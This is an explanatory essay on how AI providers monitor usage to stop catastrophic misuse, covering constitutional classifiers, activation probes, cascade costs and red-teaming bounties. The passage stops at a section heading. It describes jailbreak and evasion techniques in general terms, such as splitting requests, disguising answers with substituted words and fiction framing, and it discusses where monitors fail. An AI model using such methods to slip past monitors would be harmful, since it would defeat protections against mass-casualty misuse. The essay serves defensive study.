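# Monitoring AI Model Usage as a Checkpoint Against Catastrophic Misuse

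## Why model providers are proposed as a place to stop catastrophic misuse

A model provider runs a large AI model on its own or rented computers and serves it to the public over the internet. Every question and answer passes through those computers, so the provider can inspect them. Usage monitoring means inspecting this traffic, and how accounts behave over time, to find and stop misuse. Providers already search the traffic for ordinary crime. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes hacking, fraud, propaganda and biological misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

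Some writers on AI risk also want providers to look for something much rarer, a person or small group seeking a model's help with an attack that could kill thousands or millions. The provider would then serve as a checkpoint that an attacker has to pass through, where someone can inspect requests and refuse them. The proposal makes most sense when compared with population surveillance, the more drastic proposal it might replace. Population surveillance means continuously observing everyone, suspected or not, to stop attacks before they happen.

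### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for such surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do moderate harm or bring mixed results, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

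His main illustration is an altered history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the altered history, a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, which would spread the secret. If a government closed the physics departments, many idle physicists would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would still discover the method. Confiscating glass and batteries might become politically possible after a few cities had been destroyed, but by then many people would have hidden some.

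Stated exactly, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give humanity capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade, or anything as bad. The default condition has three parts:

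- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make even a universally condemned act virtually impossible.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, and so no dependable way to solve coordination problems that touch states' vital security interests.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

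Of the types of vulnerability Bostrom describes, usage monitoring is mainly relevant to the one illustrated by "easy nukes", in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. (The others concern powerful states with reasons to strike, very large numbers of people who each do slight damage, and accidents.) The greater the possible harm, the harder it must be to cause if civilisation is to survive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend that year making a germ whose single release kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. In a world of eight billion, that is over eight thousand people, and very few of them would be enough if they had the means.

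Bostrom arrives at policing by considering the alternatives. Halting technology in general is hopeless and would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing particular lines of research can help. Changing people's motives does surprisingly little, because nobody knows how many willing attackers a given black ball would require, and Bostrom spreads his uncertainty about evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual (the number of willing attackers) lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, that is a tenth to a twentieth of the range, which fits his estimate that halving the residual might cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. Secrecy fails because others rediscover the idea, control of materials fails where the materials are everywhere, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught. The remaining option is to intercept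 anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. In its full form, which he calls a "high-tech panopticon", this means watching everybody all the time.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the world is not vulnerable. He does not say that surveillance would be worth its dangers on balance. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts even the milder claim, common among technologists, that small groups are growing more destructive. He has seen no data showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else, and he warns against basing policy on extreme cases. His complaint about data is fair, but it weakens the claim of an existing trend more than the hypothesis itself, since a black ball would by definition break with the historical record.

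### From watching everyone to watching a service

Bostrom's own paper contains an early form of the narrower idea, which is to monitor a service that a dangerous project has to use instead of monitoring the population. He writes that whether interception can work depends on how long the technology takes to deploy, how observable the steps are, and whether anyone can tell them from behaviour that society wants to allow. For DNA synthesis, he suggests that a small number of closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, rather than letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. He adds that such partial measures cover only certain kinds of scenarios and might be temporary.

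Proponents of usage monitoring treat a capable AI model as a service of the same kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the usual threat, in which people with modest resources want to commit mass murder and a model is good enough to raise a novice to the level of an expert in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that, unlike a search engine, a model can sort reliable from unreliable advice in the contradictory material online and help when a procedure goes wrong.

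Uplift is the standard term for how much more someone can achieve with a model than with the other means available. Anthropic measured it in a trial that gave participants two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on the graders' scale. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, with its safeguards removed scored 63 per cent, about two and a half times as high. Every participant still made critical errors, and the trial tested only written plans, so the result shows that a model can help but not how much it would help in a laboratory.

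The idea also depends on only a few companies being able to run the strongest models. A 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, describes a supply chain in which a handful of firms make the specialised chips and a small number of cloud companies deliver the computing power. In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt supposes that a model would help a would-be bioterrorist only by giving something like many hours of expert advice, which would take hundreds or thousands of questions. On that assumption, he argues, a provider that monitored the questions could ban the user and call the police long before the advice was complete.

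Usage monitoring falls between withholding dangerous models and controlling the physical inputs to an attack. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner describes an argument common in AI safety circles: AI will make massively harmful attacks much easier, enough people want to commit them, and society cannot reliably prevent them, so the only remedy is to keep such models out of general circulation. She accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. Usage monitoring is one way to act on that view, because the provider keeps selling the model and looks for the few customers who should not have it. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes starting at a later checkpoint, with physical inputs such as DNA orders and specialised equipment, because controls there work whether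 or not the attacker's model has safeguards. The two approaches can be used together.

### How a request travels and where a provider can look

When a biology student asks a chatbot how a certain virus enters human cells, the app sends the question, called a prompt, to the provider's servers along with the student's account identity. A business customer would more likely connect its own software through a programming interface and pass on questions from users the provider doesn't know. Before the model answers, the provider can run the prompt through a classifier, a smaller model or program that labels text, or a model's internal activity, as harmful or harmless. A spam filter is a familiar example. The model then produces its answer piece by piece, and a classifier can check that too and stop it midway. Anthropic's risk report describes safeguards of this kind, which monitor inputs and outputs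 in real time and block material that a weapon-maker would need.

After the student gets an answer, the provider may still hold a copy of the exchange. Slower and more expensive programs can search stored conversations, compare an account's requests from different days, and pass suspicious cases to staff, who can close the account or inform the authorities. Companies differ over how much this later stage is worth. In 2025 Anthropic planned to use such offline monitoring to find new ways round its safeguards, but by February 2026 it had given the measure less weight because the results were not actionable enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the release of a model with critical hacking abilities, still lists offline detection and threat disruption as a layer of the company's defence.

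How well a monitor works depends on its recall, which is the share of dangerous requests it flags, and on its false positives, which are the harmless requests it flags. Our student's request would be a false positive if the word "virus" were enough to trigger a flag. Suppose a hundred out of a million requests are dangerous. A monitor that flags eighty of them has a recall of 80 per cent. If it also flags one in a thousand harmless requests, it produces about a thousand false positives, so more than nine in ten of the requests it flags are harmless.

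Greenblatt argued that monitoring can stop an attacker even if it catches only a small share of dangerous requests. Suppose that staff can review only the most suspicious 0.1 per cent of requests, that this gives them a 5 per cent chance of catching any one dangerous request, and that an attacker needs to make a hundred of them. The attacker's chance of escaping detection every time is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. With two hundred such attackers, though, about one would succeed on average. Greenblatt would therefore require the provider to strengthen the monitoring or close the service once more than three police investigations are open. The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught. An attacker who finds one wording that the monitor misses may well get the other ninety-nine requests past it, and catching the attacker would then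 depend on noticing the search for that wording.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should prevent, such as a forbidden request presented as a scene in a novel. A universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker.

Even a perfect reader of text would have trouble judging dual-use work, which can help or harm. Knowing how a virus escapes the immune system helps both people who design vaccines and people who want to defeat vaccines. David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), takes Anthropic's threat report as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. He also notes that its biological cases concern researchers whose work has dual-use implications. These cases are better evidence that people test the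 limits than that Bostrom's residual has appeared.

None of this applies to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Meta's Llama 2 is an early example. If the student runs such a model on a laboratory computer, the question about the virus never reaches a provider.

### Other safeguards that resemble usage monitoring

Providers also train models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, against 59 per cent for the model before it. If the provider does nothing beyond refusing, though, the person can try again a minute later. A monitor is separate from the model, so it keeps working when a jailbreak succeeds, and it records who tried. Greenblatt's scheme relies on that record because he expected models to stay easy to jailbreak.

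Tests before release, such as Anthropic's planning trial, help a company decide how much protection a model needs. They cannot identify a particular attacker because the model has no customers yet.

Misuse monitoring is most easily confused with monitoring that watches a model for its own misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company applies this second kind to all outside use in which Astra operates software tools. The programs look much like misuse classifiers, but they look for wrongdoing by the model rather than the user. When the misbehaviour monitor pauses a task in one of OpenAI's apps, the company may ask the user to review what the model was about to do, which would make little sense if the user were the suspect.

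### The argument in five premises

The case for usage monitoring as a replacement for population surveillance, at least against attacks that draw on AI, comes to this:

1. The attacker gains decisively from a capable model.
2. The attacker's use of the model passes through a provider who inspects it.
3. The inspection recognises the use as dangerous.
4. Recognition leads someone to stop the attacker in time.
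5. The cost to privacy and honest work is lower than that of population surveillance.

Monitoring stops an attack only if premises 1 to 4 all hold for it: the attack depends on a model, it goes through a provider that inspects usage, the provider recognises it, and somebody halts it. The shares of attacks that meet each condition multiply. If nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed met the first condition, and nine in ten of those left met each later one (invented figures), monitoring would stop about two in three. That would be a great deal of protection by the standards of ordinary policing but far too little by Bostrom's, because in his worst cases one successful attack is enough for catastrophe.

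Premise 1 (decisive gain) fails if attackers can do as well without a model, or if they lack something a model cannot supply, such as materials or hands-on skill. Anthropic's first laboratory trial, in 2024, found no uplift, but this is weak evidence because the trial had eight participants and fairly basic tasks, and models have improved enormously since. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* cites a later randomised trial in which AI helped with particular laboratory tasks but did not significantly raise success across the core tasks as a whole.

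Premise 2 fails when the attacker uses an open-weight model or when a provider serves a model without monitoring its use. Even a careful company can fail to monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed running those 133 million conversations without its biological filters. Customers may also prefer less inspection. One reader of Greenblatt's proposal imagined a biology student who gets tired of temporary bans and pays more for a competitor's laxer model.

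Recognition (premise 3) could fail because the text of a request may not show whether it is misuse. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that monitors infer a user's circumstances from the request itself, which the user wrote and can falsify. An attacker might also split a project into requests that each look harmless, or find a jailbreak that deceives both the monitor and the model.

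Providers can stop misuse in time (premise 4) only if the dangerous help comes slowly and somebody acts on the warning. Another of Greenblatt's readers objected that a model with superhuman skill in biology might provide enough help in a handful of answers. Greenblatt agreed that this seemed right, but thought it might happen only after AI had already transformed the world. The response to a warning can also fail. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes in a commentary that banned users can move to another company's model, and that providers may pass threat information to the authorities but have no clear duty to do so.

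Premise 5, that monitoring does less harm than population surveillance, could fail because of the scale of monitoring. Reading everyone's conversations with a machine they confide in is itself a form of mass observation, and a monitor's mistakes affect people with honest reasons to ask. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to hacking. The premise also assumes that governments would accept monitoring instead of population surveillance. If they adopted both, the public would bear the harms of both.

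## How classifiers screen prompts and answers

Premise 3 (recognition) requires a provider to find a few dangerous requests among an enormous number of harmless ones, usually while the user waits. The simplest method would be to have a second language model judge every conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that this could double the cost of the service if the second model were as capable as the first. A much smaller model would be cheaper but less accurate. The designs that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published since 2025 are meant to achieve most of the large model's accuracy at a small fraction of its cost.

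### A written constitution and two classifiers

Anthropic's current safeguards developed from a system that Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The system starts with a constitution, a document that lists in plain language what the model may and may not help with. In the chemical weapons example, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted list includes naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without a permitted list, a classifier tends to flag far too much harmless chemistry.

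The team had language models write examples of misuse rather than collecting real ones, which are presumably scarce. A model with no training in refusal produced questions for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removed any refusals. Programs multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and a further model generated new attacks. The team also added harmless material from contractors. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add it to the constitution and generate new examples with the same process. The method's weakness is that the classifier learns mainly about dangers that someone thought to list.

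The team used these examples to fine-tune two language models, which means it trained existing models further for a narrow task. One, the input classifier, reads the prompt before the main model begins to answer, and the other, the output classifier, reads only the answer. After each new token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off when the estimate passes a threshold.

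Judging unfinished text is harder than judging a complete answer, but it spares the user a long wait. A 500-token answer might open with 100 tokens of school chemistry and then turn to a forbidden synthesis. If the classifier needed the whole answer, the provider would have to hold back all 500 tokens, and every other user would also have to wait for a complete answer. A classifier that scores each token lets the provider show the text as it is generated and stop soon after the synthesis begins. In this system a stop was final, so the team tried training on the highest score so far instead of the latest one, and this improved the classifier.

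The software that cuts off a flagged answer also has to work. During testing, an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One tester's report first looked like a universal jailbreak, but investigation showed that it depended on this error.

Running the two classifiers increased the computing Anthropic needed to serve the model by 23.7 per cent. That is a large increase to apply to every conversation when very few are harmful.

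### Reading the answer together with the question

Splitting the work between two classifiers left a gap, because the output classifier never read the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two families of attack that exploited the split. Some attackers broke a forbidden request into pieces inside a longer harmless text, so that the input classifier did not recognise it. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing a chemical's name with an innocent word. Such an answer can look harmless to the output classifier, which has not seen the question that set up the substitution.

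Disguising prompts or answers to evade a classifier can also make the model less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent correctly in normal conditions, 49 per cent under one disguise and 32.3 per cent under another. A would-be weapon-maker who cannot check the answers would be badly served by a model this inaccurate. But the difference between the two disguises suggests that some reduce accuracy much less than others, and a patient attacker could keep looking for a better one.

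Anthropic's remedy was the exchange classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. It first checks the prompt alone. As the main model answers, it reads each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and everything written so far. It stores its earlier work on the prompt so that it doesn't have to start again with every batch. The team did not need to train a new classifier, since the existing input classifier worked well when it was also given the answer. Testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt as with the older pair of classifiers.

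The improvement made the system even more expensive to run. It needed about 50 per cent more computing than its predecessor because the exchange classifier, which ran on every answer, was a larger model than the fairly small output classifier it replaced.

### The cost of a cascade

A cascade reduces this cost by reserving the expensive classifier for suspicious conversations. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes a small share on to a second, more accurate one. Let c₁ be the cost of the first stage and c₂ the cost of the second, both per conversation and both as a share of the computing that the main model uses. Every conversation goes through the first stage and costs c₁. A share p goes on to the second stage and costs a further c₂ each, which comes to p·c₂ when averaged over all the traffic. The average cost of monitoring a conversation is therefore

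c₁ + p·c₂

Suppose that the first stage costs 1 per cent of the main model's computing, the second costs 50 per cent, and 5 per cent of traffic goes on. The total is 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or 3.5 per cent. Running the second stage on everything would cost 50 per cent, about fourteen times as much. If the first stage were less selective and passed on 20 per cent, the total would rise to 11 per cent. (The calculation treats suspicious conversations as average in length. If they run longer, c₂ has to be the average cost of those conversations in particular.)

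The first-stage classifier can tolerate many false positives, because each one uses only a little more computing and the user probably never notices. Misses are more serious because the second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so the cascade can't catch more than its first stage does. If the first stage flags 95 per cent of dangerous conversations and the second confirms 90 per cent of those, the cascade stops 85.5 per cent. Engineers therefore set the first threshold low and accept a larger p.

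In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the formula gives 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The whole system used less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute. Much of that reduction came from updating the second-stage classifier, which would have cut compute to a third by itself.

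The first stage accounts for a third of a unit of compute out of 0.43, or 77 per cent. Its model takes little compute to run, but it reads everything. Making the second stage more efficient could no longer save much, so the next improvement had to come from a first stage that used almost no compute.

### Linear probes

A linear probe can serve as this first stage because it reuses work the main model has already done. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. The computer normally discards these numbers afterwards. A probe is a small classifier that reads them instead of the text. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the main model's size, with almost no extra computation.

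For the token at position t, the probe computes

pₜ = σ(w·aₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here aₜ is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The result, z, is called a logit. The function σ converts it into a probability of harm. A logit of 0 becomes 50 per cent, and a logit of 3 becomes about 95 per cent. With only two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b equal to −1, the logit would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability of harm about 82 per cent. Training finds weights that give high probabilities for harmful conversations and low probabilities for harmless ones.

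A real probe has far more weights but still needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Reading every layer is worth the extra computation, since the team's probes did worse when they read fewer.

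A single odd token can give a harmless conversation a high score, so the team averaged the probe's logits over 16 consecutive tokens during training. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number.

Training is also difficult because each label describes a whole conversation, while the probe has to score every token. Two conversations might have the same harmless opening, with only one going on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training would label the opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to give plainly harmless text a score of 50 per cent. The team therefore weighted each token in training by how harmful the probe already rated it. The harmless opening then has almost no effect on training, while confident false alarms have a large one. Combining this weighting with averaging worked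 better than using either alone.

On a fixed collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe nearly matched a classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it block anything by itself. In the final system the probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines the two logits:

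z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe's logit is 2, which alone would mean an 88 per cent probability of harm, and the classifier's is −3, or about 5 per cent. The combined logit is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44 per cent. Whether the user gets the answer depends on the threshold. Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On the testers' jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

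When the team ran the system on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of it to the second stage, and the system used about a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier needs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7 per cent for the first generation. With a probe as the first stage, c₁ is close to zero and the formula reduces to p·c₂. If the probe also passed on 5.5 per cent of the Opus traffic, the second stage would use about 18 per cent as much computing as the main model on each conversation it read, which is practical only because the probe sends it so few.

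Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers, since an attacker can choose the words of a prompt but has much less control over the activations those words produce. This is plausible and fits the different pattern of mistakes, but Kramár and colleagues found that their own methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

### OpenAI's topic filter and pausing monitor

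OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with its July models, describes a cascade that starts with a different check. The first tier is a fast classifier that determines only whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The second is a "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI trained to apply a written classification of threats. It determines which category, if any, an answer falls into and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk.

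The biology student's question about how a virus enters human cells would trigger the topical classifier. The reasoner would presumably classify it as an ordinary textbook question, and the student would get an answer. A request for help with a failing experiment on a respiratory virus could be blocked, because OpenAI reserves that kind of laboratory help for organisations it has vetted.

As Cunningham and colleagues point out, Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts, while OpenAI's looks for certain subjects. The subject of a conversation should be easier to recognise than its danger, and a topical classifier does not have to infer anyone's intentions. But it also sends the reasoner the conversations of every honest biologist and every programmer who mentions a security flaw. In the cost formula, p therefore cannot fall much below the share of traffic on these subjects, which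 could be large for a programming assistant. OpenAI's account of the monitor includes neither p nor the reasoner's cost, so nobody outside the company can fill in the formula.

The GPT-5.6 family has three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of capability. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which read the model's activations as a probe does. They help identify the topic, and a flag from any topical classifier sends the conversation to the reasoner. In higher-risk uses, they also monitor the answer as the model writes it. If the activations suggest that harmful content is about to appear, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system ends the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending text.

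A pause disrupts users less than the final stop in Anthropic's first system. If the activation classifier wrongly flags an answer, the user still gets it after a short wait, so OpenAI can set the classifier to trigger more readily. The second check must still be reliable, because a mistake there either blocks a legitimate answer or gives an attacker the harmful text. OpenAI also lets users in its own apps retry a prompt on a less capable model, which makes a wrongful block less disruptive for honest users.

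OpenAI had to train the activation classifiers separately for each model, since different models produce different patterns of activations. But a text classifier can in principle be reused with a new model.

OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, but changed the safeguards around it. The main addition to misuse monitoring applies to accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher-risk. For these accounts, the monitor reads a wider context and the model refuses a broader range of hacking help. OpenAI says the purpose is to handle context across conversations. The cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, kept the safeguards of their GPT-5.6 namesakes.

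### Google DeepMind's probe for very long prompts

The design that Kramár and colleagues published for Google DeepMind's Gemini models covers only hacking and reads only the prompt. A probe scores the activations that the prompt produces, and the system compares the score with two thresholds. It allows requests that score below the lower threshold and treats those above the upper one as misuse. For scores in between, a language model with written instructions decides. Anthropic's system, by contrast, runs a second check on everything flagged as suspicious.

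Passing about 8 per cent of prompts from the probe to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone. The team also reports that such a cascade could make fewer errors than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap at most settings, so the cost saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Google drew on the findings for the probes it has since put into its public Gemini services.

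The team's main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several large programs, and a harmful request may take up only a few lines. The simplest probe averages its token scores (logits) over the whole prompt. Suppose 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt are harmful and score 5, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.999, almost exactly what a harmless prompt would get. In the team's tests, the averaging probe missed nearly every attack inside a long prompt.

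One remedy is to use the highest score instead of the average. The 100 harmful tokens then stand out, but so does any harmless token with a high score, and a million tokens provide many chances for one to occur. Some probes that used the highest score flagged a large share of long harmless prompts. The probe that the team selected for further experiments takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. A short harmful passage can still trigger it, but a single high-scoring token usually cannot. Training an existing type of probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

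The paper is unusually open about how the team set its thresholds. The team weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as the false positive rate on harmless security questions. These weights are sensible for a commercial service because attacks are very rare, so a 1 per cent error rate would affect far more ordinary users than attackers. They are less obviously right for a checkpoint against mass murder, where one missed attack can do more harm than inconveniencing a great many customers. The same probe could serve either purpose, because moving a threshold requires no new training.

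### What to read, when to interrupt, and at what cost

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, a probe that the company Reflection AI built for its Beam model. Its designers measured its effect on a working service, which helps to compare these choices. The probe has about 350,000 weights and updates a small internal memory at each token, so its score can reflect what came earlier in the conversation.

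| Design | What it reads | When it can intervene | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 | Text of the prompt and of the answer, separately | Before the answer or at any token | 23.7% more computing |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Activations, then text of the whole exchange if suspicious | During the answer | Roughly 1% more computing |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Activations and text, then text again if the topic is sensitive | During the answer, with a pause for checking | None published |
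| Kramár and colleagues, 2026 | Activations from the prompt, then its text if the probe is unsure | Before the answer | About a fiftieth of the cost of Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
| Alfano and colleagues, 2026 | Activations from prompt and answer | During the answer | 0.6% to 4.8% less output |

A classifier that reads only the prompt can intervene earliest, but it can't account for how the model will respond. If the model refuses a harmful request, there may be nothing left to block. Reflection AI's probe scores requests and answers separately, and its designers wanted the score to drop when the model refuses. To train it to do this, they labelled each passage of a conversation instead of the whole. Probes trained on passage labels were much better at locating the harm, while probes trained on one label per conversation were slightly better at detecting whether it contained any. A provider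 that wants to interrupt at the right moment needs to locate the harm, but detecting it may be enough for choosing conversations to review later.

Normally, only the company running a model can monitor it with probes, because they require access to the model's activations. A business customer that builds an app on the model can still screen the text that passes through its own software, but it would have to pay for a separate classifier.

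The timing of an alarm depends partly on how the provider connects the monitor. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a paper on software for running probes, distinguishes inline probes from asynchronous ones. An inline probe can stop an answer before the next token, but the model has to wait for it. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, but the model may have written more of the answer by the time the probe raises an alarm. The provider also has to decide what happens if an inline probe doesn't respond in time. The system can "fail open" and let the answer continue, or "fail closed" and stop it. Against a catastrophic attack, a provider would want the system to fail closed, even though every such failure would then interrupt honest users.

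Delay matters most when the model acts as an agent, running commands and using software as well as writing text. A provider can withhold a paragraph that the user has not yet seen, but it may be unable to undo a command. OpenAI's monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself runs asynchronously, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes.

Even an inline probe may detect harm late. Alfano and colleagues tested theirs on 2,828 agent conversations that contained harm. The first alert came before the first harmful passage in 279 conversations, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. The probe raised no alert in the other 168. A late alert is still useful if, as Greenblatt assumed, the attacker needs many more answers.

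The same team's measurements show that counting only a probe's arithmetic understates its effect on a service. Their system releases each token only after the probe has scored it, so users wait for the score as well as the model. They ran Beam on four processors with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of those processors, the service produced 4.8 per cent less text, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6 per cent, but output per processor fell by about a fifth, so sharing is better when processors are scarce. Since sharing reduces output by only about 5 per cent, computing cost gives a provider little reason to leave its traffic unscreened.

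## How much dangerous use the classifiers catch and miss

To estimate how much dangerous use their classifiers miss, companies invite people to attack the system (red-teaming) and run the classifier on examples that experts have already judged dangerous. Neither method counts the dangerous requests missed in live traffic, because a company that could identify those requests would presumably have blocked them.

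### Red-teaming at Anthropic

Anthropic tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

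Anthropic then built a milder version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. That increase was not statistically significant, but if it is real, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them.

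In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past the first question spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak was borderline because it worked on the last question only when the participant supplied parts of the answer.

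The rules made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a weapon-maker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have fixed them as attacks came in. But a real attacker may have much longer than a week and has no reason to report a success.

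Cunningham and colleagues later ran similar tests on four systems, again with eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the table, a universal jailbreak is one that got answers that detailed to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Live traffic refused |
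|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the cascade with a probe, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. One in 198,000 attempts is the lowest discovery rate in the table, but it rests on a single discovery. At the oldest system's rate, the same number of attempts would be expected to produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If each attempt is independent, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. At the rate of either system in between, the expected number is below two, so the test can't show that the newest system is better than those.

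The zero for the cascade of two text classifiers means only that the bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in the time they spent. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The 0.05 per cent is the share of all queries that the system flagged during a month-long trial on live traffic. Some of those queries may have been dangerous, so the figure is not strictly a false-positive rate. But dangerous queries are probably so rare that the two figures are almost the same.

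### Recall on hard cases

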